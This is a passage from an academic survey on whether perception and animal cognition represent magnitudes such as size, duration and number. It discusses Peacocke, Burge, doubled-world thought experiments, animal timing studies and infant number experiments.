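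Peacocke turns to Burge's perceptual constancies to explain what perceiving a magnitude takes beyond responding to it. A viewer with size constancy responds to more than the size of the trunk's image. Her response to the unusually thick young oak can show whether she responds to the tree's age.

Peacocke also thinks that the constancies for length, angle and height are arguably the most basic, because seeing a shape depends on some of them. For example, nobody can see that a tabletop is square from different sides without some constancy for distances and angles. As a realist about magnitudes, he holds that these constancies track a particular magnitude, not a number or a relation to a standard. He applies the causal part of the account to duration, frequency and musical rhythm, but he says that perceiving time has special features, and he requires that a system perceiving time also preserve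 its representations of the past.

Peacocke also inherits Burge's difficulty about which constancies count. An object's height causes the crab on the flat beach to run, whatever the object's distance. The crab only runs or stays put, so it has no separate state for each height and doesn't fit Peacocke's form very well. But we can imagine a crab that runs faster from taller things. On flat ground, the share of an object that appears above the horizon depends only on the object's height and the crab's eye height, so the crab could get its speed right without using distance. Its state would then vary with height, be caused by height, and stay the same at different distances. Peacocke's conditions help identify which magnitude this state is about, if it is about anything, but they don't settle whether it represents height or only responds to it.

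### If everything doubled overnight

The mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined that everything in the universe, including his bed and his own body, became a thousand times larger overnight. He thought he would notice nothing in the morning. The philosophers Brad Thompson and David Chalmers use a similar story, in which everything doubles in size, to argue that how things look doesn't determine how large they look in absolute terms.

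Their clearest case is Thompson's Doubled Earth, a planet where everything is twice as long, wide and tall as it is here. In Chalmers's version, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, Oscar looks at a 1-metre ruler on Earth while his counterpart looks at a 2-metre ruler on Doubled Earth. It seems arbitrary to say that only one of them is under an illusion. If both see accurately and their experiences feel exactly alike, the feel alone can't present a length of 1 metre, since if it did, Oscar's counterpart would be wrong about his ruler. Chalmers concludes that an experience of this kind represents whatever size normally causes it.

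Chalmers says that Oscar's experience represents the ruler as 1 metre long and his counterpart's represents it as 2 metres long. But Chalmers denies that the feel of the experience determines which length it represents. Peacocke treats this as the view that we don't perceive magnitudes at all, which overstates his disagreement with Chalmers.

Peacocke replies that the laws of nature don't allow the overnight change. If a person's brain doubled in length, width and height, its signals would have twice as far to travel and would arrive late. Some neurons would change their ratio of mass to volume, so parts of the brain would shift, and some paths would more than double in length while others grew less. The brain's activity would gradually diverge from what it would otherwise have been, so we can't assume that the person's experience would stay the same for decades.

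Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics seem to rule out exact doubling. But he thinks approximate cases are enough, since people of quite different sizes can have similar brains and similar experiences without any of them being under an illusion. He also argues that we can't know the laws of nature just by thinking, and that we can still ask what we should say if we discovered that the laws allowed doubling and that we lived in a doubled world. Jonathan Morgan (not the Morgan who wrote *Mindless accuracy*) sets out a further answer from Thompson in *The Phenomenal Representation of Size*. On this answer, we only need to ask whether Oscar's experience would be accurate of the scene on Doubled Earth, and nobody there has to have that experience, just as we can ask whether a belief would be true in a world where nobody holds it.

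Peacocke allows that people and their surroundings in another world could always have been twice as large, provided that the people have different brains or the laws are different. Their experiences could correctly represent the larger sizes, and someone who wanted to touch a thing 2 metres away would move 2 metres towards it. So his reply works against the overnight story but does less against Doubled Earth. If experiences in the two worlds could feel alike, he would have to accept that how an experience feels doesn't determine which magnitude it represents. He could still say that people in both worlds perceive magnitudes, because causes and actions also help determine what an experience represents.

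Morgan concludes instead that the feel of an experience determines only relative sizes, such as whether one thing is twice as large as another. This explains why we couldn't detect a uniform doubling, which would leave every ratio unchanged. Thompson objects that a large coin beside a coin half its size looks nothing like a large elephant beside an elephant half its size, although the ratio is the same. Morgan answers that the elephant, unlike the coin, also looks much larger than the viewer's own body.

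A case from Chalmers shows how hard it is to choose between these views by experiment. Suppose that a man's body and house double overnight but nothing outside does. He opens the front door, and his car looks half its old size. Chalmers calls this an illusion, because the car hasn't changed. Peacocke can say that the man misperceives the car's size. But Morgan can also find an error, since the man seems to see a car half as large as yesterday's when the ratio is really one to one. (Morgan suspects that something similar holds for time, so that nobody could tell from experience whether every duration had doubled.)

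### Does varying in step amount to representing?

Many philosophers think that perception is more like the hands of a traditional clock, which turn as the hours pass, than like a digital clock, which displays numerals. In its simplest form, the idea is that an inner magnitude, such as a neuron's firing rate, rises and falls with an outer one. But varying in step may not be enough for the inner magnitude to represent the outer one.

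Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, distinguishes several meanings of "analog". Some people mean that a representation varies continuously, and others that nobody can copy or read it with perfect precision. A third group means that it mirrors what it represents, so that one increases as the other does. A representation can have one of these properties without another. For example, clock hands that jump forward in small steps mirror the time without moving continuously. Beck also distinguishes the content of a representation, which is how it presents the world as being, from its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content.

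In *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), Peacocke counts the content of a perception as analog when the perceiver can't recognise what she perceives. Most people can see at a glance that there are three strokes on a page, but they can't tell 28 strokes from 29 without counting. So the perception of three strokes has digital content and the perception of 29 has analog content. Lengths and durations are analog by this test, since they can differ by less than anyone can notice. In *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* (2021), Peacocke similarly holds that someone can see a flock as containing *that many* birds, and so perceive a specific number, without being able to recognise the number.

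Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees. Psychologists often say that someone can tell two stimuli apart if she is right 75 percent of the time, but they could have chosen another figure. With enough trials, she should be able to tell even 28 strokes from 29 slightly more often than chance. He therefore looks at how recognition changes as a magnitude grows. If it worsens gradually, as with lengths, the content is analog. If it stays the same, as it does from one to three items, or jumps at a boundary, as it does between the sounds "da" and "ta", the content is digital.

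This affects what it takes for a perception to be accurate. If someone's experience represents exactly seven strokes, it is inaccurate when there are eight. On one of Beck's proposals, her experience of seven strokes might instead be accurate for any number from five to nine, and the range would widen to perhaps 20 to 34 for 27 strokes. Peacocke's 2014 account can accommodate this because it allows a person to perceive a magnitude as lying within a range.

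Beck's argument for analog vehicles starts from Weber's law, the principle that how easily people tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. Lines of 4 and 5 inches are as easy to tell apart as lines of 40 and 50 inches. Suppose a neuron fires once a second for each inch of a line, and its rate varies by about a tenth either way. The 4-inch and 5-inch lines then produce rates of 3.6 to 4.4 and 4.5 to 5.5. The longer lines produce rates of 36 to 44 and 45 to 55, which are the same ranges multiplied by ten, so the longer pair is no easier to tell apart.

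If the brain stored lengths in binary digits, it would store 40 as 101000, 39 as 100111 and 32 as 100000. If noise flipped digits at random, one flip would turn 40 into 32, but turning it into 39 would take four. People would therefore often confuse 40 inches with 32 and rarely with 39, which is the opposite of what happens. Beck accepts that this doesn't prove his case, because someone could invent a pattern of noise that made a digital system obey Weber's law, but he thinks such a pattern would be ad hoc. His own explanation also needs an assumption about noise. If the firing rate always varied by one, whatever the length, the 40-inch and 50-inch lines would be much easier to tell apart than the shorter pair. Either the noise has to grow with the rate or the rate has to grow with the logarithm of the length, but this is still a simpler assumption than a digital system would need.

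None of this shows that varying in step is enough for representation. Beck supposes that the brain represents length and asks what form the representation takes. According to Marshall, Peacocke expects a matching structure *when* one magnitude represents another. This doesn't imply that a matching structure makes something a representation. A pole's shadow, for example, has the matching structure but represents nothing. Weber's law wouldn't exclude such cases, because a bathroom scale whose errors grew in proportion to the load would also obey it.

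A representation also doesn't have to rise and fall with the quantity it represents. A sailor who records her distance in binary writes 100111 at 39 miles, 101000 at 40 and 101001 at 41. The number of 1s goes from four to two to three, but each entry still represents how far she has sailed, and each could be wrong.

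## Does well-timed behaviour show that an animal represents time?

An animal can turn up at the right moment without representing time. Viera, in *The Sense of Time*, describes pelicans that appear at the dock whenever a fishing fleet comes in. The fleet returns at about the same hour every day, but the pelicans only need to hear the boats to arrive on time. Other animals keep to a schedule even without sights or sounds to guide them, so something inside them must be keeping time. Burge and Peacocke disagree about what else is required for such an animal to represent time.

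Burge and Peacocke both start from temporal sensitivity, which is a functional correlation between an organism's states and some feature of time, such as order or duration. The daily rhythm of sleeping and waking is an example. Gross points out that temporal sensitivity doesn't have to involve the senses, because this rhythm can run without any signal from outside. Burge and Peacocke agree that temporal sensitivity isn't representation on its own. Burge thinks it becomes representation once an animal uses it in perceiving other things. Peacocke thinks that this condition counts too many animals as representing time, and that an animal also has to keep track of its own past.

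### From perception to memory to time

Burge holds that any animal able to perceive anything must be able to represent time. He doesn't say the same about space. He allows that there could be an animal that sees only colours, and that opens its shell for some and closes it for others, without representing where anything is. Gross sets out Burge's argument about time in six steps, which come to this:

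1. An animal that perceives must be able to use its perceptions to guide what it does.
2. It can't always use a perception at the very moment it has it.
3. When the use comes later, memory has to link it to the earlier perception.
4. This link requires sensitivity to temporal order.
5. Temporal sensitivity that is coordinated with perception in this way is enough for representing time.
6. So any animal that can perceive can represent time.

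Burge includes the first step because he thinks what an animal does helps determine what its perceptions are about. If a perception never affected the animal, there would be too little to determine its content. He counts almost anything as a use, including blushing and a deer freezing in headlights.

He says little in defence of the fourth step, so Gross offers a defence for him. Suppose an animal sees something red and then something green, and still remembers the red thing while it looks at the green one. It can see the green thing while remembering the red one only if the red thing came first. In the opposite order, it would see red and remember green. Its states therefore vary with the order of events, which is a basic kind of sensitivity to order.

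The fifth step takes the argument from sensitivity to representation, and Burge supports it with examples. A bee that finds sugar water at a certain point in its daily cycle comes back at the same time the next day. An animal that watches a moving thing has to combine where the thing was with where it is now. Liu (2026), in *Temporal Representation*, illustrates this with a ball that rolls from left to right. The viewer's visual system has to register the positions in order and treat them as positions of one ball, not of several similar balls that appear one after another. Burge concludes that even a simple perception has a temporal part, in that the animal sees something as red *now*.

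### A tenth of a second

Gross accepts that the bee and the watcher of moving things represent time, but he doesn't think every perceiver has to. He begins with the second step. He imagines a creature that sees only light and dark. The bodily change that makes it see light also makes it glow. The glow may take a while to reach a predator and scare it off, but the creature has already used its perception just by having it. It never needs to retain the perception, so it needs no memory.

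Burge could reply that a perception guides an action only if it comes before the action. In response, Gross compares two species that have nearly identical eyes, visual processing and constancies. One reacts a tenth of a second after it sees something, and the other reacts at once. If guidance requires a delay, only the slower species perceives anything. That is hard to believe, since the delay comes after all the processing that is supposed to make vision representational. The delay is also irrelevant to the reason for the first step, because an instant reaction ties a perception to the animal's needs just as well.

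In the other objection, Gross grants the delay but questions what temporal content would explain. A simple animal sees red, opens a pore and absorbs a nutrient that always comes with that colour. It starts absorbing the nutrient a tenth of a second after seeing red and is full two seconds later. The nutrient stays for at least five seconds after the colour appears, so the animal has nearly three seconds to spare. We can explain the animal's success by saying that it sees the colour and acts soon afterwards. Adding that it represents the colour first as present and then, a moment later, as just past would explain nothing more. By Burge's own explanatory rule, then, this animal perceives without representing time.

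Burge believes that the content of every perception ties it to the present, but Gross argues that this doesn't follow just from the job that perception does. A defender of Burge might reply that a perception's content should reflect everything about its role, including its timing, but Burge rejected this principle in responding to the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that a visual experience represents the thing seen as the cause of that very experience, and Burge replied that a perception can depend on a cause without representing it as a cause. In the same way, Gross argues, a perception can function to register what is present without representing it as present.

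These objections refute the claim that *every* possible perceiver represents time. They show less about real animals, because Gross's imagined creatures have only one perception at a time and a negligible delay. He thinks the case for temporal content is much stronger when an animal stores several perceptions, can use them after various delays, and its success depends on when each one occurred.

### The amakihi's timer

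The amakihi is a Hawaiian bird that drinks nectar from flowers that refill at a predictable rate. If it returns to a flower too early, it finds little nectar, and if it returns too late, a competitor may have drunk it. Liu reports that Burge credits the amakihi with representing time. An internal oscillator makes the bird sensitive to the time since it fed at a particular flower. To schedule its visits, the bird combines this sensitivity with its perception of the flower's shape, colour and place.

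Peacocke thinks a simpler mechanism would explain the bird's timing. Its nervous system might start a timer when it feeds and issue a command to return after a fixed period, such as an hour if the flowers take that long to refill. On this explanation, nothing in the bird represents an hour, or represents its last visit as past. Liu connects Peacocke's reasoning with Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that one shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain it.

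Burge can hardly object to the rule, which is close to his own view that we should attribute content only when an explanation needs it. He and Peacocke disagree about whether explaining the bird's behaviour requires more than the timer, and the answer depends partly on facts about the bird. Suppose that an amakihi comes across two flowers, one that it drained 50 minutes ago and another that it drained 20 minutes ago. Neither timer has gone off, so a bird that relied only on such timers would have no reason to prefer either flower. A bird that kept track of how long ago it had fed at each flower should choose the one it drained 50 minutes ago, which will be fuller.

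Even this result wouldn't settle whether the bird represents time. Peacocke could replace the alarm with an urge to revisit each flower, and suppose that the urge strengthens steadily after the bird has fed there. The bird would then choose the fuller flower because its urge to go there was stronger. It would be harder to explain in this way a bird that used the same interval for an unrelated purpose, such as predicting when a rival that had fed at the same moment would return, because the urge to revisit a flower wouldn't help the bird predict what the rival would do.

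### The lost wallet

Peacocke's own requirement is representational preservation. As Liu describes it, a subject has to keep representations of past events, adjust them as time passes, and combine representations from different times so that it keeps track of the same things and events. Without the adjustment, a memory of paying in a café would be false as soon as the person walked out, so "I'm paying at the counter" has to become "I was paying at the counter".

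In Peacocke's example, someone notices that her wallet isn't in her pocket. She recalls when she last used it and goes back to where she may have left it. If she had remembered a different place, she would have gone there instead. A timer can't explain this, because she isn't returning after a fixed delay and may never have lost a wallet before.

It takes a little more to show that she represents time, and not just a list of places she connects with her wallet. Suppose she paid at a baker's and then at a café. If she remembers the order, she can rule out the baker's, because she still had the wallet at the café. If she remembers only that she used the wallet in both shops, she has no reason to try the café first. So her search is better evidence that she represents time when it depends on the order of events.

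According to *Remembering events and representing time* (2020), when people recall something they have lived through, they remember the event and not the time it occupied, so this kind of memory can exist without an understanding of time. This is a reason to doubt Burge's step from memory to the representation of time, and it explains why Peacocke requires more than stored memories.

But the wallet example shows more about order than about duration. The woman can work out that she must have lost the wallet after leaving the baker's even if she has no idea whether that was ten minutes or two hours ago. She would need to represent duration to reason that an hour had passed, so the café that was about to close must now be shut. Someone could have one ability without the other, so evidence that an animal remembers the order of events doesn't show that it represents how long they lasted.

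### Is there a constancy for duration?

Burge doesn't require a constancy for duration, but he and Peacocke disagree about whether constancy has any part in perceiving durations. Peacocke thinks a constancy is often unnecessary because duration affects the senses so directly. As Liu explains Peacocke's view, the length of a sound shows up directly in how long it stimulates the eardrum.

The auditory system doesn't have to allow for distance to get a sound's duration right. Suppose a fire alarm rings for ten seconds. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a listener 34 metres away hears the alarm start and stop a tenth of a second late. For a listener 340 metres away, both delays are one second. Both listeners hear the alarm for ten seconds. By contrast, the visual system has to allow for distance to get a pole's height right.

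A sound doesn't always last as long at the ear as it does at the source, though. Suppose an ambulance sounds its siren for ten seconds while it drives towards someone at 34 metres a second. It is 340 metres closer when the siren stops, so the end of the sound has less distance to travel and arrives a second earlier than it would if the ambulance were parked. The siren lasts ten seconds but stimulates the ear for only nine. A listener with a constancy for duration would allow for this and hear ten seconds. Such a constancy would therefore sometimes have a discrepancy to correct, although a small one at the speeds people usually encounter.

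Peacocke also appeals to the kappa effect, in which a greater distance between events makes the time between them seem longer. If three lights flash in a row, one second apart, and the third is much further from the second than the first is, people tend to judge that the second interval was longer. Peacocke argues that this doesn't fit the model of a constancy, because a change in something irrelevant makes people misjudge the duration.

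As Liu reports, Burge replied in his 2022 book that the kappa effect is an ordinary context effect, like a grey patch looking lighter against a dark background. He says it becomes much weaker when people have enough information about speed or distance. In his view, this shows that the perceptual system compensates for context but sometimes lacks the information to do it well.

Burge is right that an illusion doesn't rule out a constancy, since our perception of the lightness of paper and ink shows constancy and is still open to illusions. But the kappa effect doesn't establish a constancy for duration. We would expect people to do better with more information if they had such a constancy, but also if they were guessing the duration from the distance and the likely speed. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary what reaches the senses while keeping the duration fixed, and see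 whether people's experience of the duration stayed the same.

Liu traces the disagreement to different views of how people perceive time. Peacocke thinks people experience a duration directly, and that the experience isn't made up of experiences of other things. On Liu's reading, Burge thinks people perceive time only through the movement or order of other things. She sides with Burge on constancy, and argues that temporal representation requires it. Someone watching a red car approach has to see it as the same car, as its angle and the light change, before judging how long it took to arrive. But this example shows only that the viewer needs a constancy for cars, not for durations. And someone comparing the lengths of two musical notes may not have to track any object over time.

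### Keeping up with time without representing it

In 2019 the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack went further than Peacocke, claiming that neither animals nor human infants represent time. They accept that animals have internal timers and represent things they can't currently see. On their view, an animal keeps something like a map of its surroundings and updates the map when it learns that something has changed, but keeps no record of how things used to be. The map is always of the present, although nothing on it is marked as present.

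This account can explain the behaviour of scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. Gross treats them as a spectacular example of temporal representation because they seem to remember what they hid, where and when. In Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's experiments, jays hid peanuts and worms, which they prefer. The jays that had learned that worms go bad looked for the worms four hours after hiding them, but went for the peanuts after 124 hours.

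The jays may not remember how long ago they hid the worms, even though they seem to. Hoerl and McCormack suggest that hiding the worms starts a timer, and that when it runs out, the entry for edible worms drops off the bird's map. A shop's website might work in a similar way if it stopped listing each sandwich a day after delivery. Customers would see the right sandwiches, but not when any of them had arrived. The bird, too, would only need to know whether there are edible worms in a given place now.

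The proposal also predicts that an animal which only updates a map will go wrong if it learns of changes out of order. Suppose a traveller posts a card from Rome on Monday and another from Florence on Wednesday, but the card from Rome arrives last. A friend who believed whichever card arrived last would think she was in Rome, while one who understood the order of events would check the dates and conclude that she had gone on to Florence. If animals could correct for information that arrived out of order, a map of the present wouldn't be enough to explain how.

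Viera and Margolis (2019), in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time*, think there is already evidence against Hoerl and McCormack. They say that research on how animals perceive the order of events that reach them through different senses strongly suggests that animals represent some temporal relations. Light travels faster than sound, so the light from an event often reaches an animal before the sound does. But a brain could correct for this delay automatically, as a sound engineer shifts a soundtrack to match the picture. Such a correction would show that the animal is sensitive to order, but would leave open whether it represents one event as earlier than another.

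Pan and Carruthers, in *No doing without time*, argue from how animals learn intervals. Suppose a hummingbird drains a flower, and its map then shows the flower as empty. The bird returns after 20 clicks of its internal clock and finds the flower full. It drains it again, returns after another 10 clicks and finds almost nothing. If the clock gives the bird representations of time, it can store the information that the flower needs between 10 and 20 clicks to refill. If it doesn't, something has to switch the flower from "empty" to "full" on the bird's map after the right number of clicks, and after a different number for another kind of flower. Pan and Carruthers say they have no idea how this would happen. Yet hummingbirds do learn the refilling rates of different flowers, and bumble bees can learn to expect a reward after a given interval.

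The bird could learn to time its visits if it had an adjustable delay for each kind of flower. An empty flower would lengthen the delay slightly and a full one would shorten it, until the bird usually arrived at about the right time. Whether the delay setting itself represents the interval is a further question, which also arises for artificial agents that learn to time their actions. Such adjustment would normally take many visits, so an animal that got the interval right after one or two would be better evidence for Pan and Carruthers. Their hummingbird, though, is only an imaginary example.

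Pan and Carruthers also argue from rates. Animals that feed in patches seem to compare how quickly they are finding food in one patch with how quickly they have found it elsewhere. If a bird gets 12 drops of nectar in 4 minutes from one patch and 20 drops in 10 minutes from another, it should prefer the first, which gives 3 drops a minute instead of 2. To work this out, it has to combine an amount of nectar with an amount of time. Pan and Carruthers find it mysterious how the bird could do so if it represents only the amount of nectar.

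But something can respond to a rate without measuring time. If water runs into a leaky bucket, the level settles higher when the water runs faster, because a fuller bucket leaks more quickly. A bird's nervous system might hold a trace of recent meals that grows when the bird eats and fades when it doesn't, so its strength would reflect the rate. This explains less well how quickly animals notice a change. The level in a bucket with a small leak takes a long time to settle after the flow changes, but if the leak is large, the level rises and falls with every splash. Pan and Carruthers say that animals can be both extraordinarily good at estimating rates and quick to adapt when the rates change. That makes a simple leaky trace less plausible, although a more complicated one might still explain both abilities.

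Pan and Carruthers also doubt that we gain much by denying that animals represent time. Hoerl and McCormack say that their theory explains why people keep feeling that only the present is real, even when they believe that all times are equally real. They attribute the feeling to the old updating system that people share with animals. Pan and Carruthers reply that an agent who represents past, present and future already has a reason to treat the present as special, because it can still affect the future but can't change the past.

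### What should an animal have to do?

Peacocke's requirement may also be too strict. Liu cites Angelica Kaufmann and Arnon Cahen for the complaint that most animals' behaviour can't meet it. But Kaufmann and Cahen think that orangutans do meet Peacocke's conditions. In *Temporal representation and reasoning in non-human animals* (2019), they replied to Hoerl and McCormack with evidence about the long calls that Sumatran orangutans make about their travels. Orangutans that hear such a call can later meet or avoid the caller. Kaufmann and Cahen argue that this takes a memory of who called, adjusted for the time since the call.

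Kaufmann and Viera (2024), in *Temporal cognition in apes*, argue that the chimpanzees of the Taï forest also represent time and reason about it. Liu uses the same chimpanzees to show that animals can meet Peacocke's standard. The chimpanzees decide when to set off for a fruit tree according to how far away it is, when its fruit should be ripe and who else might get there first. They are especially careful about figs, which don't stay ripe for long. When they hunt, some wait in ambush where they expect the prey to run. Liu thinks they must be keeping and adjusting representations of past events, and that no fixed response could explain such varied behaviour.

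A fixed response certainly couldn't explain a chimpanzee's well-timed visits to fruit trees, but something short of full representational preservation might. The chimpanzee might have a map that shows certain figs as nearly ripe, along with a habit of leaving early for distant trees. Such an animal would be sophisticated, but it wouldn't have to remember any particular visit. It would be stronger evidence of such a memory if a chimpanzee saw a tree in an unusual state, such as with green figs a week later than normal, and used the date of that visit to change its plan.

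To decide such cases, Liu proposes to look at how an animal uses information about time. She contrasts two people with sand timers. One keeps an hourglass in the kitchen and waters the plants when it runs out. The other has a sand clock with marks on it, which show how much time has passed. She reads the marks while she cooks, works out how long she has left and decides whether to fit in another job. Liu says that the second person uses the information representationally and the first doesn't, and she draws three tests from the difference:

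| Test | What the animal has to do |
|---|---|
| Process tracking | Follow the passage of time itself, and not only react when an interval ends |
| Task flexibility | Use the same information about time for different tasks |
| Cognitive integration | Use it in wider reasoning, for example to set priorities or revise a plan |

Liu says that the amakihi fails all three tests of use, so it doesn't represent time. She presents this as a way to reconcile Burge and Peacocke. In her view, the constancy that Burge emphasises is necessary for representing time, and the preservation that Peacocke requires is sufficient. The amakihi may meet the first condition without meeting the second, so the tests of use are needed to decide whether it represents time.

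These tests are good for checking whether a simple alarm could explain an animal's behaviour. For example, the choice between the two half-filled flowers would measure process tracking. But an animal might fail the tests and still represent time. The person with the hourglass knows that time is passing, even though she has no other use for the information. An animal could likewise represent a duration accurately but use that representation only for feeding. To rule this out, Liu would have to show that a state with only one use can't have accuracy conditions, which Burge would deny. The amakihi's ordinary feeding also doesn't show that it would fail the tests. To find out, someone would have to give it a second task in which the same interval mattered.

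### A sense of the time of day

Viera argues that mammals represent time with much simpler equipment. He thinks they have a sense of time, just as they have senses of sight and smell, and that it lies in the circadian system, which produces the body's daily rhythms. A small brain region called the suprachiasmatic nucleus drives many of these rhythms. Its cells make proteins that slowly build up, shut off their own production and then break down, in a cycle that repeats about every 24 hours.

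An experiment on hamsters shows that the length of the daily cycle depends on this region. Researchers bred hamsters whose cycle lasted about 20 hours instead of the usual 24. When they destroyed the nucleus in hamsters of either kind, the animals slept, woke and moved about at irregular times. Implanting tissue from the other kind of hamster restored many of the rhythms, but with the donor's period, so a hamster that used to have a 24-hour day now had a 20-hour one.

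Viera distinguishes the circadian clock from an interval timer, such as the one Peacocke suggests for the amakihi. An interval timer starts at one event and measures the time until another, whereas the circadian clock cycles continuously. Animals that expect food at a certain hour still expect it after a day without food, even though there was no meal that day to start an interval timer. Interval timers also obey Weber's law, so one that was typically off by a tenth would be off by about two hours after 20 hours. Viera says that circadian behaviour doesn't show this growing error.

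He concludes that each state of the clock represents the present as having a certain property, such as being early in the night. The state doesn't represent the time in hours, or how long ago anything happened. It can also misrepresent the present. After a long flight, a traveller's body clock may be in its midnight state when it is noon where she has landed. The rest of her body still follows the clock, so she feels sleepy at the wrong time.

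One objection to calling this a sense is that time doesn't act on the clock the way light acts on the eye. Viera replies that a sense only needs to carry information, and that this doesn't always require a causal link. If two televisions receive the same broadcast, anyone who watches one can tell what is on the other, though neither affects the other. A clock carries information about the time because its parts change at a steady rate, and those changes need no cause other than the clock's own earlier states. His reply conflicts with the spirit of Peacocke's view that a magnitude must help to cause our perceptions of it. Peacocke could answer that the time of day is a position in a cycle, not a magnitude, and keep his causal requirement for durations.

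Viera's explanation of error is more controversial. He says that a clock misrepresents the time when it has the function of carrying information about the time and fails to do so. Burge rejects the idea that error is a failure of biological function, and he would count the clock as only temporal sensitivity until the animal used it in perceiving something. Viera makes his case only for mammals, but his explanation of error doesn't depend on having a brain, so it seems to apply very widely. He mentions that in 1729 Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan noticed that the leaves of a mimosa open and close on a daily cycle even without outside cues. The plant benefits from this rhythm only if it matches the real day, so a mimosa with a disturbed rhythm would seem to misrepresent the time.

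A referee suggested to Viera that the nucleus might only issue commands to start various processes, as a conductor signals to musicians when to come in, without conveying the time to the body. Viera answers that this would change our understanding of what the nucleus sends out, but not of what it represents. Yet he also holds that the content of a sensory state depends on what other systems use it for, and an organ that only receives a command to start doesn't obviously use any information about the time. He can say that obeying the commands benefits an animal only as long as they match the time of day. But the amakihi's timer also benefits the bird only as long as it matches the refilling of the flowers. If being useful in this way were enough for representation, the command that Peacocke proposed as an alternative to representing time would itself represent an interval.

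## Does the sense of number represent number or something that varies with it?

Even when an animal represents a quantity, it can be hard to tell which one. Human babies and many animals can tell a large collection from a small one without counting. Most psychologists explain this by an approximate number system, a capacity to represent roughly how many things there are. Adults use it too, as when they see at a glance that one tree holds more birds than another. But a collection of more things usually takes up more room, has more total surface and contains more edges. Just as someone looking at an oak sees its thickness and not its age, the animal may be representing one of these other quantities instead of number.

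### Rough numbers

The approximate number system follows Weber's law, as judgements of length do, so how well someone can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio. Suppose someone can just tell 8 dots from 12. She can then just tell 16 from 24, because in both pairs the larger number is one and a half times the smaller. She can't tell 16 from 20, although they differ by four, as 8 and 12 do, because 20 is only one and a quarter times 16.

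Infants need a larger ratio. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed six-month-olds a series of displays with the same number of dots until they lost interest, then changed the number. Those used to 8 dots looked longer at 16 but not at 12. By nine months, babies can tell apart numbers in the ratio 2 to 3.

Some psychologists think that such a rough system can't represent numbers. Eight is exactly one more than seven, and Rafael Núñez argues that anyone with a basic grasp of eight must treat it as a different category from seven. Susan Carey points out that the system treats 5 and 6 as more alike than 4 and 5, although both pairs differ by one. Clarke and Beck (2021), in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, reject this reasoning, though Beck had once accepted Carey's version of it. They reply that weights are exact too, and people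 still represent them roughly. Someone who lifts a suitcase and finds it about as heavy as a full bucket is still representing its weight.

Clarke and Beck suspect that the critics assume, without saying so, that to represent something one must be sensitive to *all* its essential properties. This is false, because water is essentially H₂O, yet someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water. Clarke and Beck find it more plausible that one must be sensitive to *some* of the thing's essential properties. A critic who accepts this weaker principle still has to explain why exactness must be one of them.

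The weak principle doesn't show that the system represents number, either. It states only a requirement, and number shares many essential properties with other quantities. For example, we can also order lengths and add them. The case that the system represents number therefore depends on experiments that separate number from the quantities that usually vary with it.

### Sixteen dots, drawn three ways

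Nobody can change the number of dots in a display and nothing else. Take 8 dots with a radius of 10 millimetres each, and compare them with three ways of drawing 16:

| Display | Radius of each dot | Total area of dots | Total length of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dots | 10 mm | 25 cm² | 50 cm |
| 16 dots of the same size | 10 mm | 50 cm² | 101 cm |
| 16 dots with the same total area | 7.1 mm | 25 cm² | 71 cm |
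| 16 dots with the same total outline | 5 mm | 13 cm² | 50 cm |

A baby who can tell any of these 16-dot displays from the 8 dots may have noticed the area, the outlines or the size of the dots rather than their number. Density is also a problem, because 16 dots are twice as dense as 8 in the same space and fill twice the space at the same density.

Xu and Spelke dealt with this by dividing the controls between two stages, as de Hevia, Castaldi and colleagues explain in *Perceiving numerosity from birth* (2017). First, one group of babies got used to displays of 8 dots and another to displays of 16. On average, both groups saw the same total dot area, length of outline and area covered by the whole display. Then every baby saw new displays of 8 and 16 dots, all with the same dot size and density. A baby who noticed only dot size or density should have found both new displays equally interesting.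 If the babies noticed only total area, both groups should have preferred the same display, since they had got used to the same area. Instead, each group looked longer at the display with the number of dots it had not seen before.

The number of dots equals their density multiplied by the area they cover, so 2 dots per square centimetre over 8 square centimetres makes 16 dots. A baby whose visual system multiplied these two quantities would respond just as Xu and Spelke's babies did. This combination of features can therefore explain the babies' responses, although De Hevia and colleagues conclude that no feature of the displays other than number, and no combination of such features, can do so.

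This doesn't help someone who denies that babies represent number, because a visual system that did this sum would have worked out the number. Clarke and Beck compare representing number to seeing depth. The visual system works out depth from several cues, but people see the depth and not the cues. Saying that people represent depth gives a single explanation of their judgements, whichever cue is available, and also explains why the visual system uses those cues.

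Sceptics such as Titia Gebuis and Tali Leibovich suggest that people may switch between cues, going by dot size when the experimenter fixes the total area and by total area when the experimenter fixes dot size. Clarke and Beck accept that this is conceivable but want a rule that explains which cues people use across many experiments. Without such a rule, the sceptic can explain any success after the event.

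The sceptics have evidence that other features affect judgements of number, such as people's tendency to overestimate the number of dots when the dots are widely spread. But Clarke and Beck point out that people's judgements of duration also shift with the size and brightness of what they see, and their judgements of area shift with the number of items. If these effects showed that people don't represent number, they would also show that people don't represent duration or area.

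Researchers also disagree about which quantity people judge best. Guido Cicchini, Giovanni Anobile and David Burr found in 2016 that adults were more sensitive to differences in number than to differences in area or density. This would be surprising if people worked out number from rough estimates of the other two. Sami Yousif and Frank Keil replied that the advantage disappears if one uses the area people perceive, which differs from the true area. But they also said perceived area can't fully explain how people estimate number.

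De Hevia and colleagues describe a study in which Evelyn Eger and others trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell how many items a person was looking at. The classifier used recordings of activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. The researchers trained it on displays where item size stayed the same, so total area grew with number. It did just as well on displays where total area stayed the same, which it would have failed to do if it had learned to detect only total area. The result shows that this activity varies with number separately from area, but not that the brain uses the activity to represent number.

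### Twelve sounds and twelve shapes

A sequence of sounds has no visible area or outline, so matching sounds to objects should be a good way to rule out visual cues. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), Izard, Sann and colleagues played newborns sequences of sounds and showed them arrays of 4 to 18 objects. According to de Hevia and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, newborns who heard 12 sounds looked longer at 12 objects than at 4.

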